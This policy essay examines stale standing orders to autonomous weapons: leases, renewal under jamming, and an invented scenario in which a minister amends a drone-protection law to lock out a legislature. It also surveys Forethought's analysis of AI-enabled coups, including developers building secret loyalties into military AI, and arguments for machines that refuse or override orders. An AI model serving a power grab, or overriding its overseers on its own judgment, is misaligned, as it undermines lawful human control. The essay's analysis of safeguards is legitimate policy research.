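Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is the main American rule for weapons that search for their targets. It does not cover mines. It counts a weapon as autonomous if, after someone switches it on, the weapon can pick and attack targets unaided. According to Oktenli's summary, such a weapon should stop or ask its operator when it cannot finish an engagement within the limits set for time, area, surroundings and operation.

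Under this rule, a weapon whose time limit expires can request operator input if it is still in contact, but otherwise it can only stop. The rule sets no maximum, so a commander could set the limit at ten minutes or ten weeks. It covers only a single engagement, so whether the weapon may then search for another target depends on the instructions the commander has stored in it.

The current version of the directive appears to be the one dated January 25, 2023. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari 2026), prepared in August 2026 by a law professor at the University of Exeter, still relies on that version. The directive is department policy, so the department can change it without a vote in Congress.

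### The UN talks

Governments have discussed international rules on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the UN convention that includes the mine protocol. In 2023 their expert group recommended that states limit, when necessary, the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation. The group gave no specific time limit comparable to the 30 and 120 days for mines. It has since worked on a "rolling text", a draft that its chair revises as talks proceed. The version of June 5, 2026 describes the weapons as able to "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by a human operator.

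On September 4, 2026, opposition from the United States and Russia put agreement at the autonomous weapons talks in doubt (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). The group's mandate ran out that month, and governments left the decision on the draft to a review conference in November (Hiebert, *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*).

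### The fields of a stored permission

Suppose armed patrol robots replace the guards at the air base by the river. The general's order must then be written as a set of fields in a file. The target type might be two or more people carrying long weapons, the area a two-kilometre belt, and the time window dusk to dawn for the next 90 days. The conditions might require a confirmed position and a base alert level of "high". The file must also record the version of the software that interprets it.

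The target type becomes outdated when the people who match it change. After the raiders make peace, the only armed groups near the river may be shepherds and police. The recognition software can also fail on scenes unlike those in its training data. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston that would not perform well on images of Russia or Germany. Such a model can assign high confidence to wrong answers.

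The area is defined by coordinates, which stay the same even if the town builds a market there. The limit also depends on the robot's estimate of its position, which an enemy can corrupt by sending false navigation signals.

A clock can check the time window, but that may not make it the safest field, because someone has to decide when the window starts. A mine's window starts when an army lays it and runs out once. A robot returns to base to recharge, and if each launch starts a new 90 days, the permission never ends. Presidents have restarted the 60-day limit on unauthorized wars in much the same way.

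A machine can measure some conditions, while a person has to enter others. For example, the robot can test its own radio link but cannot find out whether the raids have stopped. The file relies on the alert level for that, so if an officer forgets to lower it, the order stays in force after the peace.

The software version is the least obvious field, because a change to it can widen an order without changing its wording. After an update, the robots might classify a farmer's hoe as a rifle, or recognize armed people at twice the distance, but the general approved the old behaviour. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes one remedy, built for software agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. When someone swaps the model inside the agent, the system recalculates the agent's authority. If the authority has changed, a counter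 goes up, and a gateway rejects any action approved under an earlier number. A routine patch that leaves the authority the same doesn't move the counter, so it doesn't cancel earlier approvals.

The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is lawful. The Red Cross holds that the user must do this before launching an autonomous weapon. Sari argues that the user cannot fully do this at activation, because the duty concerns the actual person or object attacked, which the weapon has not yet found. Part of the check therefore happens later, inside the machine. Researchers also have not settled how long an assessment made at activation stays valid. It might hold for days in a desert battle but could fail within an hour on a road that refugees have begun to use.

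### Cutting permission fast and restoring it slowly

Oktenli's proposal deals with how a weapon regains permission after correctly losing it. His example is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. Its radio link drops, its satellite navigation becomes unreliable and smoke hides the ground, so the software narrows what it may do. Then it receives one clean position signal. If the software treats recovery as the reverse of failure, that signal restores full permission at once, though it may have arrived only because an enemy paused its jamming for a few seconds.

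His rule is "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately." If any required condition fails, the permission should be cut immediately. Restoring it should take sustained evidence, confirmation from an independent source, fresh input from an operator, or a combination of these. Engineers build the same asymmetry into thermostats, which turn the heating on at one temperature and off at a higher one so that it doesn't keep switching on and off around a single point.

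Oktenli would have the military write down the conditions for each type of action, from navigating to firing, before it fields a weapon. A recovered permission would stay tied to the evidence that justified it, so if the target track, the navigation fix or the model version changed before the weapon fired, the old approval would no longer count. Testers would use pulses of interference to try to trick the recovery step. He doesn't propose one recovery time for all weapons, because a short-range defence against a mass of incoming missiles needs a different rule from a drone near civilians.

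Research on software agents takes a similar approach. *Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority* (2026) describes the problem of "execution under stale authority," in which a system checks its authority when it accepts a task but acts later, after the facts have changed. It proposes checking again at the moment of action and halting if the authority no longer holds. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) tested a policy that restricts an agent immediately and lets it recover cautiously, and found that a single design choice substantially changed how long restriction and recovery took. A commander or engineer therefore has to choose the speed of recovery deliberately, though these tests did not involve weapons.

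Oktenli's rule covers evidence that sensors can collect. It could extend to facts that people report, such as a ceasefire. The patrol robots' permission would then be cut on the day the two sides signed, and a few quiet nights or a lost radio message would not restore that permission. But someone would have to be obliged to report the ceasefire to the machines, and a commander who liked the old order could neglect to report it.

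### Leases

In computing, a lease grants one computer the use of something on another for a fixed term. The permission ends with the term unless the holder renews it, so nobody has to report that it should end. Cary Gray and David Cheriton described leases for shared files in 1989. Home routers lease network addresses in the same way. A laptop that stays connected keeps renewing its address, and if someone takes the laptop away, the lease expires and the router can reassign the address.

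A lease is useful for armed machines because their permission to fire ends unless someone renews it. If the general retires, forgets or dies, the robots stop firing when the term runs out. An ordinary order stays in force until someone cancels it. The American Modular Pack Mine System came close to a lease. Soldiers could restart its four-hour clock by radio up to three times, for about 13 hours in all, after which the mines destroyed themselves.

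A shorter lease ends an outdated order sooner, but it also lets an enemy stop the robots with less jamming. Suppose a general renews the robots' 24-hour lease every six hours. If the general stops renewing it, the robots may keep shooting for up to 24 hours. A withdrawal order would work faster if it got through, and the lease is the fallback if it doesn't. An enemy would have to block renewals for 18 to 24 hours before the robots stopped. With a one-hour lease, the robots would stop within an hour, whether the general stopped renewing it or an enemy blocked the renewals.

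### Jamming the renewal signal

The main objection to leases is that an enemy who knows armed machines stop firing without a signal will block the signal and then attack. This is already a practical concern in Ukraine, where both sides constantly jam drones. Americans for Responsible Innovation calls operation without communications the strongest military case for autonomy, because an autonomous machine can continue its mission when one that needs a signal "goes inert". President Eisenhower gave air defence commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons for a similar reason.

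Oktenli answers a version of this objection about jammed sensors. He argues that the enemy is already jamming, and that leaving a weapon with full permission while its evidence is poor does not defeat the jamming but "simply converts uncertainty into permission". He would instead design a minimum set of useful functions in advance, so that a weapon that may no longer fire can still navigate, keep watching a target, relay data or return to base. Some targets might stay permitted if several of the weapon's own sensors agree on them.

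This only partly answers the objection to a lease. A robot that keeps watching while raiders cross the river has not protected the base, and people could die. Longer leases and links that are harder to block help. *Speed and Risk* (2026) describes how drones in Ukraine trail fibre-optic cable in response to heavy electronic warfare. Patrol robots that return to a base could renew their leases by plugging in, which no radio jammer can prevent. Robots at a base that expects a siege could have a longer lease than those guarding a capital in peacetime, where an enemy is less likely to jam anything and a stale order is more dangerous.

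Letting a machine keep its permission when signals stop is also risky, because anyone who wants to preserve an old order only has to block its withdrawal. A foreign enemy could do this, but so could a commander who has turned against the government and switches off the receivers. The robots would then go on acting on the last order they received. Americans for Responsible Innovation says more broadly that the risk of unintended attacks is highest when machines are out of contact, because humans cannot recall them.

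### What a timer cannot check

A timer ends a permission on schedule, but it cannot verify that a renewal is legitimate. Digital signatures can partly address this. If the robots accept only renewals with a valid signature, each one must come from someone holding the right key. The signature does not prove that this person still lawfully holds office, or that the raids have resumed. A renewal from a general who seized the base and its keys this morning would pass the same check as the one the lawful general sent yesterday. Security therefore also depends on who holds the keys and whether the machines can reject an unlawful order.

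Evidence has a similar weakness if the person who wants the permission can produce it. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) considers software agents that earn more authority by showing competence, and argues that such a system becomes a way to gain power if whoever benefits can manufacture the proof. It proposes that the grantor set a ceiling when giving the permission, which no later evidence can raise. Even an attacker who corrupts all the evidence could not push the agent's authority above that ceiling.

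At the air base, the general might set a limit of 180 days in total and exclude the main road to the capital. The commander could then renew the lease every day during the disputed election, but he could not send robots against the police on that road unless he could also replace the software that enforces these limits.

The mine protocol covers civil wars as well as wars between states, but it excludes "internal disturbances and tensions, such as riots". If a government scattered mines around a square full of protesters, it might break its own laws and human rights law, but the protocol's 30-day and 120-day limits would not apply.

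## How an old order to an autonomous force could serve a power grab

A commander who wants to turn a force against the government usually has to persuade the people in it. Patrol robots like those at the air base would not need persuading, and they might already be under an order that a lawful general gave years before.

### Soldiers as a check on coups

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the AI strategy research institute Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that even a dictator depends on other people, because armies need soldiers and governments need officials. Mature democracies rarely see coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. If robots replaced the soldiers and obeyed one person, that person could seize power without anyone else's agreement. Automating part of the army could be enough,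 since coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the rest of the army from intervening.

They expect militaries to be cautious and the public to demand that armed machines obey the law, but they still think a democracy could end up with robots that obey one leader. The head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces and so has a respectable reason to ask for obedience. Designers would also struggle to specify what a machine should do when authorities disagree about the law. War might push an army to field robots before it has vetted them, and unrest or a natural disaster might lead a head of state to deploy AI under emergency powers with little oversight. In one of their scenarios, officials buy robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival and train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. The robots then carry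 out some illegal orders.

Soldiers' reluctance is an unreliable check on a power grab, as the coups in South Korea and Myanmar showed. But the soldiers who held back at the National Assembly in Seoul in December 2024 gave legislators time to end martial law, and obedient machines would not have held back.

Forethought also describes coups in which a developer builds secret loyalties into military AI or a plotter hacks it. Rules about old orders would not stop these coups, because the plotters would not need an order.

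### What armies field in 2026

These scenarios concern systems more capable and far more widely fielded than today's. Davidson and colleagues described AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers entirely. They wrote in April 2025 that this was far beyond existing AI. AI has advanced quickly since, but armies still consist mostly of people.

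Militaries now use the most capable general models mainly for analysis and planning. According to press reports that Hiebert cites, American forces used Anthropic's model Claude, inside a Palantir system called Maven, to assess intelligence, plan strikes and simulate battles in the war with Iran. The model was also reportedly key to the raid that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) argues that AI agents can make human judgment ineffective even in these supporting roles, because they interpret the situation and take the initiative before a person decides anything.

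China is prototyping AI that can pilot uncrewed combat vehicles and identify and strike targets, according to Georgetown University researchers who analysed thousands of its army's procurement requests. They suggest that one motive is growing distrust of officers among the leadership, which has purged more than half of its top officers since 2022. Such machines could protect a ruler against a military coup, and could also make it easier for that ruler to use force that officers would refuse to use.

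President Trump ordered the US military in June 2026 to adopt AI faster (Weaver 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). In September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would put the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. According to an internal memo, the Pentagon wants the command to begin operating by October 1, 2027 (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A new command of this kind needs legislation, but the memo's two signatories wrote that if Congress passes none, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

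Forethought recommends that no single person control enough military AI to stage a coup. Putting drones under one headquarters could conflict with that recommendation. But the command's approved mission is mostly to build and supply uncrewed systems, so its commander might never direct most of them in the field.

### An invented case

Davidson and colleagues ask whom the machines obey. A narrower question is whether a plotter could use orders the machines already hold. Nobody has yet attempted a coup with an autonomous force, so the argument here is an inference from the history of standing authorizations. The country and events below are invented.

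In a hypothetical country, gunmen attack the finance ministry and the central bank. Within a week, the legislature authorizes the president to protect government sites with armed drones that patrol and respond to threats without a human deciding each act. An annex to the law lists nine sites and defines a threat as an armed attack on any of them. The defence minister may amend the annex, since the gunmen might choose other targets. The law has no end date. The legislature debates it in public before the vote, and any deputy can object. In the following weeks, the drones probably save lives.

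By June the police have caught the gunmen. The order is now out of date, but keeping it in force requires no decision that anyone could notice or refuse. Soldiers guarding the sites would cost money and complain of boredom, and their commander would want them back, but the drones put little pressure on anyone to end the mission. Forethought makes the related point that governments often leave legal powers partly unused because they lack the staff, a limit that cheap AI labour would remove.

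The next spring the minister adds six sites to the annex, including the electoral commission and the legislature, which takes only one signature. The ministry's lawyers see the change, and the official gazette prints it. The speaker of the legislature could object, but someone has been sending deputies threatening letters, and the speaker welcomes the protection. A court could hear a complaint, but it is hard to say whom an extra guard harms.

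In the autumn, protesters chain themselves to a ministry's doors for two days. The minister then changes the definition of a threat from "armed attack" to "attack or obstruction". The lawyers see the new wording, and an engineer converts it into settings for the drones. Any of them could refuse, but they would be risking their careers over a small change in wording that covers a real nuisance. The plan could fail at this stage if people outside the ministry are paying attention, because protest groups now have a reason to sue and a journalist might read about the change in the gazette.

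A year later the president loses an election. The night before deputies meet to confirm the result, the minister, who sides with the president, certifies that the session is fraudulent and obstructs the electoral commission, a protected site. By morning the drones have surrounded the legislature and nobody can enter. This step needed one new decision, the minister's finding of fact. A duty officer may have seen the certificate, but could refuse only if someone had provided a way to stop the drones. The deputies could repeal the law, but they cannot meet to vote, just as South Korea's Assembly could not after soldiers occupied it in May 1980.

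The number of people who could refuse fell from a whole legislature to perhaps one officer. With soldiers, the last step would have needed hundreds of people, and any of them might have asked why they were keeping deputies out of a building they had been guarding for those same deputies. The president also never had to request a new power. Amendments changed the place and the target, two fields of the stored permission, while the authority still came from the legislature's original vote.

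Hegseth stretched a real order across places in this way when he used Trump's memorandum of June 2025 to call up soldiers in Oregon.

### Why not issue a new order?

If the drones obey whatever the president commands, the old order adds almost nothing, because the president could tell them that morning to surround the legislature. Where a leader can declare an emergency alone, as an American president can, a new legal document is also easy to produce. Courts could also have examined the amendments in the hypothetical case, since those were new decisions. A judge blocked the Oregon call-up within a week, for example.

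An old order is useful to a plotter when a new one would meet more resistance. Forethought proposes that orders to military AI pass through several officials or need approval from several senior ones, possibly with a judge able to veto them. If a country applied such a rule only to new missions, a plotter would look for an existing mission to amend. A new order to surround a legislature would also make the plotter's purpose obvious, while adding the building to an existing order's list of sites would look like routine administration. Lawsuits are a weaker obstacle because a plotter may need only a day or two, but a judge can block an openly unlawful order faster than one backed by an old vote and years of accepted practice.

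Police chiefs and army officers outside the plot would have to decide quickly whether to intervene. If the drones had been at the legislature for a year under a law the deputies had passed, some officers would wait for an explanation, as some did in Seoul when Chun Doo-hwan's men seized the army chief in 1979.

Some people who would use an old order to seize power would also never write a new one. Davidson and colleagues argue that many potential usurpers are opportunists who would act only if they found themselves able to do it easily. A president who had not planned a coup could lose an election and then find that armed drones already surround the legislature and that their instructions are easy to change.

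How much the old order helps a plotter therefore depends on what the drones check. It is unnecessary if they obey one person without question, and of little use if they correctly understand why the legislature gave the permission. It helps most when the drones carry out any order that is formally valid. Designers who want armed machines to respect the law might well build drones of this kind first, since checking a signature and a statute is easier than checking a purpose.

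### Machines that obey only lawful orders

*Law-Following AI*, a law review article by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), proposes a more demanding standard. It argues that AI agents, especially those that governments use, should be loyal to their users only within the law and should refuse illegal instructions from anyone. It contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which would break the law whenever it served their user and they expected to get away with it.

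Human officials work under a similar rule. In American law, an agent has to obey only lawful instructions, and soldiers must disobey some unlawful orders, even from the president. Fear of prison and lawsuits helps keep officials within the law but would not deter a machine, so the article argues for building in obedience to law from the start. It concedes that such a machine need not follow every law perfectly and may sometimes take an action that could turn out to be illegal.

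In the paper's hypothetical example of abuse, a president in 2032 secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill a rival candidate, and they hack his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. This is an easy case for a law-following agent, which would refuse because murder is illegal on any reading of the law.

A stale order is a harder case for law-following AI because the order is still valid. More than forty scholars discussed the proposal for such AI at a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025. According to O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, one open question was the central difficulty here: whether the AI should follow the words of a law, as a textualist would, or consider what the law was for, as a purposivist would.

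In the invented case, a textualist drone would find that the minister had the power to amend the annex, had done so properly and had signed a certificate of obstruction. A purposivist drone would refuse the order, because the legislature wanted protection from gunmen and could hardly have meant to lock itself out. But a textualist drone might refuse too, because a law-following machine has to obey the whole law, and the constitution presumably protects the legislature's right to meet. A usurper would therefore try to make the law look uncertain, as the minister does by calling the session fraudulent. Davidson and colleagues ask what an AI should do in a constitutional crisis where authorities disagree about what is legal, but they have no settled answer.

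The workshop also considered an AI that decides whether an action is legal by predicting what a court would do. This could make the problem of stale orders worse, because American judges have often left it to politicians to say when a war is over, as they did in *Ludecke v. Watkins*. An AI that predicted their rulings accurately would often conclude that it should keep obeying the old order.

Better legal skill would not solve the problem either, because whether an order is stale depends mostly on facts about the world. AI systems have improved quickly at legal work. On law school exams set by researchers, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 never scored above a B in 2022, while the company's later o3 model received several A+ grades. But a drone's software could contain every relevant precedent and still lack the information to determine whether the gunmen had accomplices who remain at large.

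Very strict obedience also carries a risk. According to O'Keefe and colleagues, research on privacy law suggests that automated enforcement can give rarely enforced rules effects that legislators never intended. Something similar could happen with old permissions. Many do no harm because officials have lost track of them, as they had with the emergency powers that Senate staff catalogued in 1973. An AI agent could find all such permissions in minutes for any president who asked, and it would be right to report that they were lawful.

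### Letting the machine ask

Instead of obeying or refusing, a machine could ask a person to confirm the order. *Law-Following AI* expects agents to consult human lawyers in some hard cases, but not on every legal question, because that would make them too slow to be useful. With a standing order, a sensible time to ask is when someone applies it to a new place or a new kind of person. The drones would then have asked when the minister added the legislature, when "obstruction" entered the definition, and when the deputies themselves were treated as the threat. Each question would have left a record, and someone would have had to approve the new use.

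The protection depends on who is asked to confirm a change to the order. A minister will confirm his own amendment. Asking the legislature would mean a usurper needs consent from the body he is trying to overpower, but deputies may be on holiday when real gunmen appear at a site that isn't on the list. A judge on call could answer in some cases, but that would bring courts into military decisions that they usually avoid.

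The drones also need a default while they wait for an answer. They could keep protecting the original nine sites from armed attack, which the legislature clearly approved, and take no action under the new terms. They would still shoot at gunmen outside the central bank, and they would let the deputies in. This requires them to detect when they are about to do something new, which is easier than determining whether the emergency is over. They have to compare the action with the original grant, because each of the minister's changes departed only slightly from the terms before it.

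### The danger of machines that judge for themselves

A bolder design would let the machine decide for itself that its authority had ended. The drones would recognise that no attack had occurred for a year and stand down. Davidson and colleagues favour a move in this direction. They observe that today's military AI is designed only to follow instructions, with human operators responsible for legality, and they want autonomous systems to make their own judgments and sometimes refuse orders that a leader insists are legal. They also expect people to be reluctant to trust a machine with that discretion.

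The reluctance is reasonable, because a highly autonomous system with slightly wrong values could do irreversible harm while overriding people for what it calculates to be good reasons. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) generally favours AI that can decline harmful instructions, but it illustrates this danger with HAL 9000, the ship's computer that turns on its crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Soldiers make different mistakes from one another, but a thousand drones with the same software would all misjudge a situation in the same way at once.

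Plotters could exploit a machine's judgment as well. A foreign enemy might fake news of a ceasefire to make the drones leave their posts, and a usurper might convince them that the elected government's term had ended and he was now the lawful authority. Forethought warns that leaders could use AI to write justifications good enough to persuade military AI.

An autonomous force that stands down when it is unsure of its order could help a coup as much as one that obeys. For weapons whose sensors fail, Burak Oktenli proposes that uncertainty should reduce what a machine does but never expand it. Applied here, that rule would have kept the drones from shutting out the deputies. But suppose the usurper has a few hundred loyal soldiers, and the drones are the only guard at the legislature's door. If the drones decide that their order has lapsed and fly home, the soldiers can walk in. This is a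 further reason to prefer a machine that asks whether its order still holds while continuing its original task.

If a legislature sets no end date for a permission and drones judge when it has ended, their answer depends on how a company or a ministry trained them. The engineers who did the training would in effect be making the legislature's decision.

### The dispute over "any lawful use"

In 2026 the American government and its AI suppliers argued over whether a supplier may forbid military uses that the law allows. Anthropic's contracts for national security work prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January Hegseth directed the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the wording, and Anthropic refused, according to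 Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news site's summary of a court opinion. Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal hours later (Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026)).

The Pentagon has a reasonable point. Voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon but have no say over a company's terms of service, and a commander would not want a supplier deciding which lawful missions to support. Anthropic replied that the law has gaps. Amodei's example was that the government could buy commercial data about Americans and analyse it with AI, and current law would not count this as mass surveillance (The Decoder's *The Pentagon OpenAI Anthropic fallout comes down to three words*).

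Anthropic sued over the designation, but on September 25 a federal appeals court upheld it, 2–1 (Stanciuc 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). On October 13 the company asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). On November 20, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case.

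The dispute matters to the coup argument because Forethought recommends terms of service as a safeguard, partly since a government cannot change them by itself. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic and signed with another supplier without changing Anthropic's terms. If the ruling stands, a company that keeps such a limit in its terms risks being excluded too.

### Does a contract fix the law at signing?

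OpenAI says its agreement protects the same limits. The clause published in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lets the department use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes". It bars the system from directing autonomous weapons on its own only where a law, a regulation or department policy "requires human control". OpenAI says later changes would not loosen the limits, because the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today". Katrina Mulligan, who leads its national security partnerships, said OpenAI meant the law "applicable at the time the contract is signed".

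Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, conclude that the published contract text doesn't freeze the law. Courts ordinarily judge a contract's legality by the law in force when it is performed. In 1871, a railroad gave a couple free lifetime passes to settle an injury claim. Congress banned free passes in 1906, and in 1911 the U.S. Supreme Court held that the couple could no longer enforce the promise. In a 1996 case over failing savings banks, the Court read a clause requiring compliance with "all applicable" laws as a duty to obey future laws too. Parties who want to fix the law at a given date normally write an explicit freezing clause, and the published text has none.

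Their reading of the text is convincing, but the precedents prove less than they suggest. The cases show that a contract cannot stop Congress from changing the law, or keep a promise enforceable once Congress has banned it. OpenAI's worry is the opposite, that the government will relax its rules and use the system more freely. Nothing in those cases prevents a customer from agreeing to use a product more narrowly than the law permits. Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare was a promise of that kind, and it did not depend on the date of any law. OpenAI's clause is weaker because its limits depend on rules that the Pentagon writes. The best evidence that the contract freezes those rules is that it cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by date, January 25, 2023, but it does so only in a sentence about testing.

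The borrowed rules are also uncertain. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) says American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a looser standard than human control. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* reports that a Pentagon memo of January 2026 "apparently removed" even that requirement, although the 2023 directive seems to remain in force. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, notes that there is no agreed definition of "autonomous weapons." An analysis in Lawfare concludes that limits like these leave the Pentagon to interpret them, and that outsiders cannot judge how the claimed freeze works without seeing the full agreement.

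OpenAI has protections beyond the wording of its contract. It supplies its models only through the cloud, runs its own safety filters and keeps staff with security clearances involved. It also argues that fully autonomous weapons would need models running on the device. That argument is good for a drone over a jammed battlefield but weaker for drones guarding buildings in a capital, where a reliable connection could let a remote model direct them. OpenAI's filters might still block such a use, but that safeguard would depend on the company's willingness to enforce its limits against the government.

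The line most relevant to a domestic power grab prohibits the system from supporting law enforcement "except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act and other applicable law". The 1878 act bars the army from enforcing domestic law unless the Constitution or Congress has authorized it. A standing authorization from Congress would meet that exception as long as it remained in force, even after its reason had passed.

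If "lawful" refers to the law at signing, it would protect against permissions the government later created or widened, but not against those that were already stale. If it refers to the law at the time of use, a repeal would take effect at once, but so would a looser policy. The 2001 war authorization was in force when OpenAI signed in February 2026 and is in force now, so an operation that validly relies on it counts as lawful on either reading.

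## Proposals for better expiry and renewal rules

Congress voted for the 2001 war authorization once and has never had to renew it. In 2004, Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, proposed requiring governments to win a new vote every few months to extend an emergency, each time with a larger majority. Jacob Gersen, a law professor at Harvard, made a broader case for laws that expire. Temporary powers in the United States and France since 2001 offer some evidence about how such rules work, and parts of these rules could apply to orders stored in armed machines.

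### Ackerman's rising majorities

In *The Emergency Constitution*, Ackerman (2004) proposed a plan for responding to occasional large terrorist attacks. He argued that an attack like September 11 does not threaten a state's survival, but it frightens people so badly that politicians can use the panic to gain permanent powers. His plan lets a government react strongly at first, then makes the reaction harder to prolong.

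The executive could act alone for one week if the legislature is in session and for at most two weeks if it is not. The emergency would then end unless a majority of legislators voted to extend it for two or three months. Another two months would require 60 percent, the two months after that 70 percent, and every later extension 80 percent. The 80 percent threshold would first apply about six to seven and a half months after the emergency began. In the 435-member US House, the four thresholds would be 218, 261, 305 and 348 votes.

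Ackerman expects the rising thresholds to change behaviour well before anyone loses a vote. A president who will need the other party's support in two months has a reason to use the powers mildly. The governing party can't easily campaign as the nation's saviour when the emergency depends on its opponents. Legislators who voted yes during the panic can also change sides without looking weak by telling voters that they supported the emergency twice and that the situation is now under control. In his example, the emergency ends when a vote to extend it falls short at 79–21.

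A government could not avoid the high threshold by letting an emergency lapse and declaring another, because the required majority would fall by the same steps and on the same schedule as it rose. A government that had just failed to win an 80 percent vote would still need 70 percent two months later. Presidents who restarted the 60-day clock on unauthorized wars faced no such obstacle.

Ackerman also saw that a government that needs its opponents' votes will be tempted to hide its mistakes from them. He would therefore give opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency. The opposition would also hold the chair, with the governing party choosing from three opposition nominees. The committees would have immediate access to all documents and would report to the other legislators before each vote, in secret session if necessary.

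Under the Roman Republic's simpler rule, consuls could appoint a dictator in a crisis, but not themselves, and the dictator's six-month term could not be renewed. According to Ackerman, Rome named about ninety dictators over three centuries and none broke the limit. He rejects the Roman method for modern states because it would replace an experienced leader during a crisis.

South Africa's 1996 constitution uses rising majorities in two steps. It limits a state of emergency to 21 days, lets a majority of the National Assembly extend it for up to three months, and requires 60 percent for each later extension. When COVID-19 arrived, the government avoided this procedure by declaring a "state of disaster" under an ordinary law that let a minister extend it month by month. The state of disaster lasted two years. Strict limits on one kind of emergency can thus lead a government to declare another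 kind with looser limits.

### The critics' case

Laurence Tribe of Harvard and Patrick Gudridge of the University of Miami replied within months in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (2004). They object above all to setting aside much of ordinary constitutional law during an emergency, but they also point out that Ackerman never settles which powers an emergency would confer. He mostly discusses detaining suspects without the usual evidence, but elsewhere he seems to allow an open-ended list of measures. This is a serious gap, because a legislature that votes every two months on an undefined permission has little control over how broadly the holder uses it.

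They also doubt that the emergencies would be short, writing that "hundreds of days is not a short time". They say that if attacks came every five years and each led to six months of emergency, emergencies would take up a very large percentage of the time. The share would be a tenth, which is less alarming than they suggest, although six months is a long time to detain an innocent person.

Their argument about politics is better. If an attack on a shopping mall killed a dozen people, few politicians would want to tell the victims' families that it was not an emergency, so governments would declare emergencies after lesser attacks too. The public would then come to see the declarations as empty exercises. Ackerman concedes that officials would be tempted to use emergency powers more often once a procedure for them exists.

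Tribe and Gudridge add that much effective counterterrorism is dull, continuous work, such as translating and comparing intelligence. They think it needs a narrow, lasting power rather than the broad, short-lived one Ackerman proposes. Armed machines raise the same issue, because a country may need automated air defence at its borders every night for decades but armed drones outside its electoral commission for only a few weeks.

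The 80 percent threshold also works only if the opposition holds more than a fifth of the seats and can vote freely. In El Salvador, 57 of 60 deputies, or 95 percent, approved the October 2026 extension, so Ackerman's rule would not have stopped it. He assumed that modern societies are too divided to maintain such majorities for long, unless attackers keep striking. In the United States, he expected Congress to adopt the plan as a statute, which a later Congress could repeal by an ordinary majority if the president agreed.

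### Gersen's case for temporary laws

Ackerman's plan is one form of a more general idea. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) analysed statutes that end on a fixed date unless the legislature acts. An end date shifts the work of getting a bill through both chambers and past a possible veto from people who want to repeal the law to people who want to keep it. For example, a president's veto can protect a permanent war authorization from repeal, but it can't renew one that is expiring.

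Gersen's argument applies best to newly discovered dangers. Legislators who act just after a shock know little about the threat and may overestimate it. With a temporary law, they can act at once and decide again when they know more. The executive also has to come back and account for how it used the power, which gives the legislature more influence over it.

Kysar (2011) disagrees with Gersen, arguing that expiry dates do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Fagan and Faure (2012), in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars*, find Kysar's argument compelling for tax law but think it goes too far as a general rule. Gersen's argument may be especially hard to apply to security powers, because much of the relevant information is secret and held by the agency that wants the renewal.

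American states have long used expiry dates for agencies and regulations, and their experience gives both sides some support. Quandt's *The economic effects of sunset laws*, a summary of a 2025 study, reports that these laws work best when legislators might really let something expire and must actively choose to renew it. Otherwise the dates become "symbolic deadlines". The study measured economic gains rather than protection against abuse, but the same conditions matter for emergency powers.

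### The Patriot Act's temporary powers

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act in October 2001 and set 16 of its sections to expire at the end of 2005. After a short extension, it made 14 of them permanent in March 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USA PATRIOT Improvement and Reauthorization Act of 2005*. Of the two that stayed temporary, one let investigators obtain "roving" wiretaps, which follow a suspect from phone to phone, and the other, section 215, let them obtain court orders for "any tangible thing" relevant to a terrorism or foreign intelligence investigation. Congress had added a third temporary power in 2004 to cover the "lone wolf", a foreign terrorism suspect with no known link to a group or government.

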